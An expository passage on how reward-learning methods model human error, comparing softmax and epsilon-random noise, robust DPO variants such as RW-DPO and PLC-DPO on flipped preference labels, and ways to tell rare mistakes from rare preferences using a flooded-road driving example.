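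### Slips, misperception, misunderstanding and fatigue

Softmax works best for mistakes that come from misperceiving the options. The chess players who blundered after long thought were trying to compare their options, and the number of ways to go wrong affected them roughly as softmax predicts. But the chance of such a mistake depends on how different the options look, which may have little to do with how bad the mistake is. The two nearly match when a driver compares travel times, but not when the driver can't see that a road is flooded. In that case the learner would need a lower β for that turning than for the rest of the trip.

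For slips, such as a blink, a wrong button or a missed exit, a minimum error rate that holds however costly the mistake is more plausible, because the person never compares the options. This minimum may still vary by situation, since a driver may turn off the radio on a cliff road to concentrate. The chess results also suggest that it can be low among skilled people, at least for completely random moves. Slips may also favour habitual or nearby actions rather than being spread evenly across all available ones. If so, ε is a poor measure of how often people slip into any particular disaster.

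Large errors caused by misunderstanding are concentrated in particular people. A worker who thinks the van should collect sheep will repeatedly prefer crashes with them, whatever the stated cost, but will seem accurate on pairs without sheep. A model that gives every answer the same small chance of being random describes such a worker poorly. A model that gives each person a separate reliability does better, but it can also discount this worker's sound judgements about road surfaces. Practice and comprehension checks address the misunderstanding more directly. Trembles became less frequent with experience in the gambling experiments, which suggests that practice helps.

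The evidence on fatigue is the weakest. A tired person might judge values less precisely, which would lower β, or stop comparing options altogether, which would raise ε. Time pressure in chess is only a rough substitute for tiredness, and the monkeys' lapses are evidence against fatigue as the cause. An experimenter could distinguish the two effects by repeating some obvious choices late in a long session, because errors on obvious choices would show a higher ε most clearly.

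## Which assumption recovers the reward best on the same data?

Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so researchers compare learners on simulated people whose rewards they have set. They can then measure the error in the inferred reward in two ways. The direction error is the angle, in radians, between the inferred feature weights and the true ones. The relative error is the distance between the two sets of weights divided by the size of the true weights, so it also counts errors of scale. If a learner infers every weight at half its true size, its direction error is 0 and its relative error is 0.5.

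Luo and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, testing many of the methods described so far and their own method, RW-DPO, on the same simulated data.

### How RW-DPO weighs a label

RW-DPO gives each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. If softmax gives the recorded label a probability of p, RW-DPO gives it

w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

With w = 1 this is plain softmax. With w = ½ the probability is one half under every reward, so the label carries no information. With w = 0 the learner treats the label as reversed. The Copas likelihood is the special case in which every comparison has the same weight, 1 − f, where f is the flip rate.

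A learner that could choose all the weights freely could explain away any label. RW-DPO therefore charges for lost reliability. Writing u for −log w, so that a fully trusted label has u = 0, the charge is

λu − u²/(2a) while u is below aλ, and aλ²/2 from there on

The developer tunes the constants λ and a. The penalty rises at rate λ as soon as a weight leaves 1, so a weight stays at exactly 1 unless lowering it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. The slope then falls to zero, so even a complete reversal has a penalty of only aλ²/2. If the penalty had kept rising at rate λ, it would have been infinite at w = 0. She and Owen's penalty for outliers in ordinary regression levels off for a similar reason.

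The method works in rounds:

1. Fit the reward by plain softmax, with every weight at 1.
2. For each label, compute how strongly the current reward supports it, and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort. Call the result z. It is negative if the reward contradicts the label.
3. Keep the weight at 1 if z is above a cut-off, −c, and lower it otherwise.
4. Refit the reward with the new weights, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

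Step 2 needs the division because inferred gaps grow as the learner discounts the labels that contradict them. With a fixed cut-off on the raw gaps, the learner would flag more labels in every round.

With c = 1, the first update lowers the weight of a label with z = −3 to 0.67. Later updates depend on the saturation weight, exp(−aλ), below which further loss of reliability adds no penalty. If the saturation weight is 0.3 and the reward does not change, the label's weight falls to 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.24, then reaches 0 on the seventh update. If the saturation weight is 0.005, the label's weight settles at 0.64, and no label's weight can fall below 0.61, however badly the label contradicts the reward.

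A weight of 0.64 may look like a mild discount, but for a large error it removes nearly all the influence. A label pulls on the inferred gap with force

(2w − 1) · p(1 − p) / (w · p + (1 − w)(1 − p))

When w = 0.64, a label that contradicts the reward by a gap of 10 has a force of 0.00004, compared with 1.0 under plain softmax. A label on an evenly matched pair has a force of 0.14, compared with 0.5. Reversing the extreme label would give it a force of only 0.00005 in the opposite direction, so reversing it and merely giving it less weight lead to nearly the same inferred reward. Luo and colleagues found the two settings about equally accurate in simulations. Reversal is mainly useful to a developer who wants to correct the dataset.

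### Flips on clear-cut pairs

The simulation closest to the problem of large errors used 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons with 10 or 50 features each. The true gaps followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, and softmax generated the original labels. Luo and colleagues then flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, all from pairs with a gap of at least 3.5. The table's first column shows the results. The "correct labels" row is a softmax fit to the data before the flips. Trimming discards the labels that are least probable under the fitted reward, and the shift method is the same type as R3M. The two random-flip columns average results over flip rates of 10% to 40%.

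| Method | Direction error, flips on clear pairs | Direction error, random flips | Relative error, random flips | Relative error, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.078 | 0.150 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Plain softmax (DPO) | 0.150 | 0.383 | 0.632 | 0.162 |
| Robust DPO | 0.147 | 0.383 | 0.406 | 0.445 |
| Shift method | 0.121 | 0.377 | 0.393 | 0.466 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.111 | 0.377 | 0.394 | 0.250 |
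| Trimming | 0.095 | 0.383 | 0.410 | 0.722 |
| Copas | 0.093 | 0.374 | 0.385 | 0.311 |
| RW-DPO | 0.092 | 0.378 | 0.381 | 0.178 |

If the features vary equally in all directions, the share of new pairs that a learner ranks wrongly is the angle between the learned and true reward vectors divided by π. This share is 4.8% for plain softmax, 2.9% for RW-DPO and 2.5% with correct labels. Copas, trimming and RW-DPO each remove more than three-quarters of the error added by wrong labels.

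The ranking in this column is consistent with how much influence an extreme label has under each method. That influence stays near its maximum under plain softmax and robust DPO, which did worst. The shift method caps it at a lower level and came out in between. The influence returns to zero under Copas, trimming and RW-DPO, which did best. These three were so close that a separate weight for each comparison had almost no advantage over a single constant flip rate, at least for inferring the direction of the reward.

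The weights did help to find the wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were right. PLC-DPO flagged 99%, but only 35% of its flags were right. Flips were harder to find when they could fall on closer pairs. With a minimum gap of 1.5 instead of 3.5, RW-DPO found 70% of them, and its direction error rose to 0.111, about the same as that of the other robust methods.

This simulation makes the strong assumption that people's errors hardly become rarer as the gap grows, which matches the epsilon-random model but contradicts softmax. The simulated people were wrong on about 20% of the closer pairs. About 38% of the pairs had a gap of 3.5 or more, so flipping 5% or 10% of all labels made them wrong on about 14% or 27% of these clear pairs, compared with about 1% under softmax alone. The results show how much a softmax learner loses if people make errors this way, but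 they aren't evidence that real people do.

### Direction and scale

With random flips, the robust methods had much lower relative errors than plain softmax, but their direction errors, at 0.374 to 0.383, were hardly lower than its 0.383.

Luo and colleagues explain this by symmetry. The features followed a bell curve and the labels were flipped independently of them, so the wrong labels did not favour one feature over another. A plain softmax fit therefore gets the direction of the reward right on average, and the flips only shrink its scale, which a robust method can largely correct.

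The same symmetry holds when the flips fall only on clear pairs, because whether a pair is clear depends only on its true gap. These flips also scatter the inferred direction without pulling it to one side. A robust learner can remove most of that scatter, since a wrong label on a clear pair is easy to recognise and has an unusually large influence under softmax. Random flips fall mostly on closer pairs, where a wrong label looks just like an honest misjudgement, so no method can restore the lost information.

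Real mistakes may well be more common at some feature values than at others. In a third simulation, Luo and colleagues concentrated the flips on pairs with a high value of a feature that was irrelevant to the true preference, and used skewed features so that the errors no longer balanced out. At a flip rate of 10%, the direction error was 0.277 for plain softmax, 0.250 for Copas and 0.242 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.153 for correct labels. At 40%, it was about 1.02, or 58 degrees, for all three methods. Robust methods therefore protect somewhat against biased errors, but much less than they do against unbiased errors on clear pairs.

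A planner that only maximises the inferred reward will choose the same routes if every weight doubles, but the scale matters if the planner has to add the reward to something in other units, such as a toll in pounds. It also matters in language-model training, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the reward's scale is too small, the model stays too close to where it began.

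Clear pairs show the reward's direction but reveal little about its scale, because people nearly always get them right whether the gap is 10 or 20. The evidence for scale is how often people misjudge close calls. Flips on close calls look like ordinary misjudgements, so they bias every method's estimate of the scale. If all the flips fall on clear pairs, a learner that discounts those labels and keeps the close calls at full weight can recover the scale as well as the direction. This gives some reason for optimism about rare disasters, since a learner can discount them and still estimate a driver's β from misjudged close calls.

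### The price when nobody has made a mistake

The last column of the table shows how much accuracy each method loses by guarding against flips when there are none. RW-DPO's relative error was 0.178, only slightly above plain softmax's 0.162, because it leaves most weights at exactly 1. Copas and robust DPO lost more accuracy, and trimming lost the most. When no labels are flipped, trimming discards the person's own misjudgements, which makes the person look far more precise than they are.

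Part of this gap may come from how the methods were set up. Luo and colleagues attribute the extra error to methods that assume a positive flip rate. A Copas learner that could also consider a zero rate would often choose it when given clean validation data, and would then be identical to plain softmax. It is therefore fairer to say that RW-DPO adds little error when the data contain no mistakes, while Copas does so only if the learner can find out that there are none.

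RW-DPO also depends on good tuning. With random flips, its average relative error was 0.381 when both constants were chosen from a full grid using clean validation data. The error rose to 0.420 with a choice of only three cut-offs, and to 0.479 with the cut-off fixed at 1. Plain softmax was much worse than all of these, at 0.632, but a fully tuned Copas learner, at 0.385, beat both restricted versions of RW-DPO. A developer with no clean labels to tune on therefore can't expect to match the figures in the table.

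Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO finds the right direction as the dataset grows, even if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, whereas R3M's guarantee requires that share to shrink. But their proof assumes that the initial fit points the right way and that the true gaps grow with the size of the dataset, and it does not cover the settings they used for language models.

### Training a language model on flipped labels

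For the language-model test, Luo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. These rates are realistic for ordinary label noise. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes another robust method, cites studies in which 20–40% of preferences were noisy or ambiguous.

The strongest rival was *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which treats each label as a mixture of three states: correct, flipped or tied. The method takes the model's current support for the label, subtracts the running average over recent labels, and divides by their standard deviation. A high result counts towards "correct", a low one towards "flipped", and one near zero towards "tied". The loss mixes the ordinary softmax penalty, the penalty for the reversed label, and a penalty that pulls the gap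 between the two responses towards zero. Training begins as plain DPO and applies a correction only to the extent that one state clearly dominates.

If the model supports most labels strongly, a label it supports only weakly falls below the average, so subtracting the average turns that weak support into evidence of a flip. RW-DPO does not subtract the average, so it lowers a weight only when the model contradicts the label.

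The table shows how often a separate AI judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. A rate of 50% means the two models are equally good. All models were trained for two passes over the data, and conservative and robust DPO were given the true flip rate.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
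| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did equally well and lost nothing as the flip rate rose. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their test, where PLC-DPO won 67% of comparisons with 5% of labels flipped and 62% with 30%, while robust DPO fell from 49% to 27%. That test was a single run on one small set of questions, so only the large differences mean much. Flips also still do harm early in training. After one pass over the data in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46% to 32% as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%.

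Detection of wrong labels probably doesn't explain these results, because neither method detected many. RW-DPO lowered the weights of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. At a flip rate of 10%, three-quarters of the labels it down-weighted were correct, and at 30% half of them were. PLC-DPO's corrections, recomputed from the final model, fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own experiments. With 20% of labels corrupted, a flipped label had a higher "flipped" score than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.

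If PLC-DPO can match RW-DPO while spreading its corrections evenly, most of the benefit probably comes from something other than finding the flipped labels. Both methods also beat DPO on data with no added flips. One possible reason is that they correct errors already present in UltraFeedback. Another is that both limit the effect of labels that contradict the model's own ranking, which might improve its answers even if those labels are right.

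The win rates are also a poor measure of how well a method recovers the reward. Luo and colleagues checked how often each model's implicit reward agreed with unflipped labels on new pairs. Averaged over the three flip rates, conservative DPO agreed with 66.2% of them, plain DPO with 65.2% and robust DPO with 64.6%. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, which gave the best answers, agreed with only 63.0% and 62.4%. The win rate matters more to a developer who wants a better chatbot, but this experiment gives no evidence that RW-DPO or PLC-DPO infers people's preferences more accurately than plain softmax.

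### Simulated teachers and demonstrations

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), an older benchmark, compares the two kinds of error more directly by simulating teachers who judge which of two short robot clips is better. One teacher's errors follow a softmax with β = 1. Another always knows the better clip but reports the wrong one 10% of the time, however different the clips are. The learners assumed softmax in both cases, and both teachers often led to poor performance.

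The flipping teacher errs at a fixed rate of 10%, while the softmax teacher's error rate depends on how close the clips are. The comparison therefore mixes the shape of the noise with its level, so it does not show which kind of error does more harm.

Lee and colleagues also tried to make one of the learners, PEBBLE, more robust to the teacher that flips labels by training it on soft labels of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, but this helped only marginally. Soft labels amount to the conservative penalty, which leaves an extreme error with most of its influence. Christiano and colleagues had instead built the 5% chance of a wrong label into the predicted probability, as Copas did, but Lee and colleagues did not test that version.

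There are fewer direct tests on demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues' experiments with grids and taxi journeys are the most relevant, but they compare only a few noise models and focus on demonstrations that are unreliable throughout. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) found that maximum-entropy learning could still reach the goal of a 5-by-5 grid when 80% of the trajectories were anomalous. However, the grid had no penalties or obstacles, so no move could be disastrous.

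The comparison tests also contain no true catastrophes. In the simulation with flips on clear pairs, the largest gap among 8,000 comparisons would typically be about 15, half the size of the driver's motorway error. Every dataset also had at least 100 flips, which is a different problem from a single disaster in 1,000 choices. Under softmax, an error distorts the estimate of β more when its gap is larger, so these simulations probably understate how much a softmax learner can lose. They also do not test whether any method can estimate how bad a rare hazard is. For the flooded road, that estimate ranged from seven minutes to infinity depending on the assumed ε, and a low direction error on ordinary pairs would not have narrowed that range.

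## Can a learner tell a rare mistake from a rare preference?

Suppose a driver who otherwise always stays in lane crosses a solid line to avoid a child. If the learner's other data covers only ordinary trips, the crossing looks like a large mistake, and a robust method will discount it. In Zheng and colleagues' taxi experiment, the method similarly set aside vacant taxis whose drivers had a different goal.

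Robust methods treat actions as errors when they are rare and seem to lose a lot of reward. True exceptions share both properties, because people break a rule they normally keep only when something important is at stake. More data on ordinary trips make the problem worse, since the learner becomes more confident in the reward under which the exception looks wrong. The learner could predict almost every trip correctly and still fail when a child runs into the road.

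### Softmax misreads exceptions too

A softmax learner must fit the swerve using only the features it has. If its reward covers travel time and lane-keeping but not children, it must infer either that the driver cares less about lanes or that the driver is careless, which means a lower β. Lowering β also inflates the other inferred preferences, such as the value of a river view. If the swerve was deliberate, all these changes are wrong, whereas a robust learner would lose only one observation.

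When the reward includes the relevant feature, softmax has the advantage of needing fewer demonstrations to recognise a rare preference. Suppose the learner considers many possible exceptions to the lane rule and gives "cross to avoid a child" a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. Crossing is clearly best if this exception is real, and has a reward 10 lower than staying in the lane if it is not. With β = 1, one swerve multiplies the odds in favour of the exception by about 22,000 under softmax, which raises its probability to 69%. If the learner mixes softmax with random choices and ε = 0.02, one swerve multiplies the odds by only 99, which raises the probability to 1%. A second swerve raises it to 49% and a third to 99%.

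But a learner that assumes softmax noise would infer a preference just as quickly from an accident. If the driver had swerved across the line beside a letterbox while looking at a phone, the same calculation would give a 69% probability that people cross the line to avoid letterboxes.

A mixture learner that compares all the candidate rewards can still find the exception, but more slowly. A method that searches from an initial estimate may miss it. If that estimate gives children no weight, a redescending loss gives the swerve almost no influence, so nothing moves the search towards the right reward.

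### How much one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method, even one given the true reward, can recognise a flipped comparison. Suppose option A is better than option B by d, and β = 1. Without a flip, the record lists A as preferred with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) and B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(d)). A flip swaps these two probabilities.

If flipped and correct labels are equally common, the best rule is to call the label a flip when it says B and correct when it says A. The rule fails if the person misjudged the options and the record is accurate, because the label then says B. It also fails if the person misjudged them and a flip turned the answer back into A. In both cases the cause is an honest misjudgement, so

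P(wrong about the flip) = 1 / (1 + exp(d))

No other rule does better, since this one always picks the more probable explanation.

If all n comparisons have gaps of at least d, the expected number of wrong verdicts is at most n · exp(−d), which falls to one when d = log n. If every gap is at least (1 + a) log n, with a > 0, the chance of any wrong verdict is at most n^(−a). For 1,000 comparisons and a = 0.5, the gaps must be at least 10.4, and the chance of any wrong verdict is at most about 3%. Close calls make it very unlikely that every verdict is right. With 100 comparisons at a gap of 1, the chance of classifying all of them correctly is about 1 in 40 trillion.

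The last column of the table gives the probability that a label contradicting the known preference is a flip. The calculation uses a flip rate of 1% because flips are usually much rarer than correct labels.

| Gap d | Wrong about one label, equal priors | All 1,000 labels classified correctly, equal priors | Contradicting label is a flip, if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | practically never | 2.7% |
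| 3 | 4.7% | practically never | 17% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 40% | 92% |

At a gap of 3, a surprising label is still more likely to be a misjudgement than a flip. The two become equally likely at a gap of log 99, or about 4.6.

The result assumes that the learner knows the gap, so it may be less useful for catastrophes, even though they have the largest gaps. For a common choice, such as the ring road against the river road, the learner can estimate from hundreds of other trips which is better and by how much. For a flooded road, the demonstrator's decision to enter it may be a large part of the evidence about the gap. The learner will confidently call the entry a mistake if it already believes the flood is disastrous, but will call it a choice if it believes the flood is harmless.

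### One entry in twenty visits

Suppose a driver with a high-wheeled truck passes a flooded turning 20 times and takes it once. The water would ruin an ordinary car but might not harm this truck, so the learner considers two possibilities. If the flood is harmless, the flooded road is 2 minutes slower than the alternative. If it is disastrous, taking that road is worse than the alternative by the equivalent of 30 minutes. The learner models the driver's choices as softmax with β = 1, except for a share ε made at random.

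For each possibility, the probability p of entering on any one visit is

p = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(Δ)) + ε/2, with Δ = 2 or Δ = 30

and the likelihood of the record is proportional to p · (1 − p)^19. With ε = 0.002, p is 12.0% if the flood is harmless and 0.1% if it is disastrous. With ε = 0.1, these become 15.7% and 5%.

The 19 visits on which the driver stayed out favour "disastrous" by a factor of about 11 with ε = 0.002 and 10 with ε = 0.1. The choice of ε mainly affects the single entry, which favours "harmless" by a factor of 120 with ε = 0.002 but only 3.1 with ε = 0.1. Together, the 20 visits favour "harmless" by 11 to 1 with ε = 0.002 and "disastrous" by 3 to 1 with ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.02, the two are almost equally likely. Plain softmax favours "harmless" by about 110 billion to 1.

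| Prior probability of "disastrous" | Posterior, ε = 0.002 | Posterior, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 26% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 76% |
| 90% | 45% | 97% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.7% |

The record is little help in choosing ε. If ε is 0.1, the probability of one entry in 20 visits is 38% if the flood is disastrous and 12% if it is harmless. If ε is 0.002, the probabilities are 2% and 21%. A learner could estimate ε from such records if it were given how harmful the flood is, or estimate the harm if it were given ε, but here it has neither.

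### The costs of the two failures

The learner can fail by treating a disaster as acceptable or by ignoring a legitimate exception. Suppose a planner can take the flooded road or a detour. If the flood is harmless, the flooded road saves 5 minutes. If it is disastrous, the flooded road is worse than the detour by C minutes. A planner that maximises the expected reward should enter only if the probability of disaster is below

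5 / (5 + C)

This threshold, above which the planner takes the detour, is 14% for C = 30 and 0.5% for C = 1,000. With even prior odds and ε = 0.002, the probability of disaster is 8.5%, so the planner enters if C = 30 and takes the detour if C = 1,000. The learner can't tell from the driver's record which value of C is right, because under the mixture an entry is almost equally likely at a gap of 30 and a gap of 1,000.

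If a developer is unsure about ε and the main danger is imitating a disaster, it is safer to assume a higher value, so that the learner still considers that the action may have been a disastrous mistake. In the child example, however, the disaster would come from ignoring the exception. If hitting a child is 1,000 times as bad as crossing the line needlessly, the planner should cross whenever the probability that the exception is real exceeds about 0.1%. After one swerve, that probability is 1% with ε = 0.02 and 0.2% with ε = 0.1, so the planner crosses either way. If the learner deleted the swerve, the probability would remain at 0.01% and the planner would stay in lane.

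These harms are a good reason to prefer a heavy-tailed likelihood that leaves several rewards plausible over a method that deletes outliers or returns a single reward. But they don't justify distorting the likelihood, which should reflect how often the driver actually lapses. The planner can account for the harm when it chooses an action.

### Repeated observations

More visits to the same turning reduce the dependence on ε. If the driver passes the flood another 20 times without entering, the record favours "disastrous" by 1.2 to 1 with ε = 0.002 and by 34 to 1 with ε = 0.1. After 60 visits with one entry, the odds rise to 15 to 1 and 370 to 1, respectively. A driver who found the flood harmless would have entered about seven times by then. These observations are safe to collect because the driver only has to pass the turning.

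It also helps to know who made each choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies comparisons in which people must pick one of two options. Suppose 5% of recorded choices favour a slow coastal road. Everyone may pick it by accident 5% of the time, or 5% of drivers may always want it. Anonymous records look the same in both cases, and two choices by different people disagree 9.5% of the time. But two choices by the same person disagree 9.5% of the time if the cause is accidents, and never if it is a stable preference.

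Saravanan and colleagues prove the general relation

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

where τ measures how much people's average answers differ. The proof assumes that someone's two answers are independent once their stable tendencies are fixed, which fails if they remember the first answer. The method also needs a lot of data for rare preferences. To guarantee an error in τ of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the bounds call for about 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 single choices on one question. In the coastal-road example, τ is only 0.19 even if every unusual choice reflects a stable preference.

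A stable answer may still be a mistake. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that stable differences can come from different readings of the task. For example, a worker in the delivery-van study who misunderstood the role of the sheep could keep giving the same mistaken answer.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend testing whether people give the same answer when asked again later or in different words. In their analysis of existing rating data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This does not show which verdicts were right, but it gives developers a strong reason to check what a filter removes.

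### Asking the demonstrator

A learner can ask about the one action it does not understand. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) takes this approach with a robot arm that carries a cup past a laptop. People whose demonstrations pass the laptop at very different distances may not care about the distance or may not have paid attention to it. The paper's model multiplies each feature's reward weight by a separate β for that feature, so a weight of zero and a β of zero have exactly the same effect on behaviour.

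Their robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if people were controlling them. It then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, this improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories. Asking for more demonstrations without an explanation lowered it by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first lowered it by 0.016.

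The gain was small, and the researchers ensured the explanation always named the right feature. They had also told everyone all four features mattered, so the study shows that a question can direct attention but not that it can reveal real indifference. The method is designed to find features that people neglect across many demonstrations. But a single large swerve would also increase the variation, so it might prompt a useful question.

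What people say about their past choices is not always reliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify their choice. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The texts were unfamiliar and the page did not show the two answers side by side, so this is weak evidence about someone who has just driven into a flood. It is better evidence about annotators whom a developer asks to confirm close calls. A neutral question, such as which road the driver would take next time, avoids inviting the driver to defend a choice they may not have meant to make.

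### Corrections after the act

People often undo their mistakes, which can help a learner tell a mistake from a preference. Suppose the truck driver enters the flood and immediately reverses out, which takes 5 minutes longer than driving on if the water is harmless. Under the same mixture model, the probability of reversing out of a harmless flood is 0.8% if ε is 0.002 and 5.6% if ε is 0.1. If the flood is disastrous, the probability is at least 95% for both values of ε. The two values led to opposite conclusions when the learner saw only the entry. Once it also sees the correction, both favour "disastrous" from even prior odds, by 12 to 1 with the lower ε and 53 to 1 with the higher one.

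This calculation treats the entry and the reversal as independent choices, but a driver who is still distracted will not reverse, and some disasters leave no time to. The lack of a reversal is therefore weaker evidence of a preference than the calculation implies.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, compared how people and models infer goals from actions that include mistakes. In one puzzle, a character who wants a red gem wastes a key and can no longer reach the gem. People recognised the goal as soon as the character opened the first door. A softmax model instead gave more probability to the yellow gem, the only one still within reach without a key, and so attributed the result of bad planning to a different goal.

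A model with limited planning and constant-rate slips matched people's judgements well across all 16 sequences (r = 0.87), but it did slightly worse than softmax on the sequences with a few false steps followed by a correction. Its main advantage was therefore in recognising bad plans, and the study does not support constant-rate slips over softmax for corrected false steps.

People's corrections of a robot can also provide evidence. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people. They assumed that each corrected movement was better than the one the robot had planned, but not that it was ideal. These comparisons were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, while the robot's behaviour before the correction was better for predicting future corrections. If a learned driving policy stays in lane as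 a child approaches and the passenger grabs the wheel, the timing and direction of the correction suggest what the learner has missed.

The learner still needs a reward function that can represent the person's reason for a correction. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correction can mislead a robot if the person's reason is not among the explanations the robot considers. For example, a learner without a feature for children might conclude that the passenger dislikes the right-hand lane.

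### Features of the situation

A record of the circumstances can help to separate lapses from choices if some circumstances affect attention but not the reward. For example, a phone call makes the driver less careful but does not change the depth of the flood. Suppose ε is 0.1 during calls and 0.002 otherwise, and the driver made no calls on the 19 visits without an entry. The record then favours "disastrous" by 3.5 to 1 if the entry happened during a call, and "harmless" by 11 to 1 if it did not.

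Other circumstances are ambiguous. Rain may distract the driver, but it may also make one road better than another. Xu and colleagues propose FA-DPO, a method that predicts flipped preference labels from features such as answer length. They claim that it learns as well as it would from clean data only if the estimated flip model is accurate. If people want different things from long answers than from short ones, a flexible flip model could treat that difference as error.

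Luo and colleagues describe a case in which a learner can't tell mistakes from preferences using the labels alone. Suppose the labels are flipped on exactly the clear comparisons where a second reward would give the opposite answer. The recorded labels are then the ones that someone with the second reward would have given. Plain DPO moves towards the second reward, and RW-DPO, which starts from that fit, stays near it.

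Evidence about how people made a choice could help a learner tell a rare mistake from a rare preference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the two answers before choosing. Those who agreed with one another were more likely to have reread the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the answers at least twice. These signals are better used to decide which choices to ask about than which to discard, because annotators who agree can still be wrong.

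### Cautious planning over several rewards

If the ambiguity remains, a planner can avoid actions that would be terrible under any reasonably probable reward. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances the average return over candidate rewards against the average in the worst cases, using weights chosen by the user.

In the flood example with even prior odds, ε = 0.002 and C = 30, entering gains 2 minutes on average, because the probability of disaster is only 8.5%. But disasters make up 85% of the worst 10% of cases, and entering loses 25 minutes on average in those cases, so a planner that considers only them takes the detour.

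*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example in a small maze with one tile of unknown reward. The demonstration is consistent with either crossing the tile or avoiding it. Under the average inferred reward, crossing has a value of 8.0 and going around has a value of 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations for uncertainty lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the planner goes around.

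How much caution lowers average performance depends on how well the learner represents its uncertainty. In 100 larger mazes, the paper compared planning for the average with planning for the worst 10% of cases, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible under the true reward. With a slow but accurate sampling method, caution improved the worst cases by about 2 points and lowered the average by 4. With the paper's faster approximation, it improved the worst cases by less than 1 point and lowered the average by 17.

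A cautious learner can also reject legitimate exceptions. The demonstrations in these mazes covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the truly optimal route scored badly in the worst cases because it crossed squares the learner knew little about. A cautious car might refuse to cross the line because it has rarely seen anyone do so, unless its candidate rewards also include a large penalty for hitting the child.

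Cautious planning can't compensate for a noise model that leaves the dangerous possibility with almost no probability. Starting from even odds, plain softmax lowers the probability of "disastrous" to about 1 in 110 billion after one entry into the flood. A cautious planner that focuses on the worst 10% of cases still drives into the flood, because almost none of those cases are disasters.
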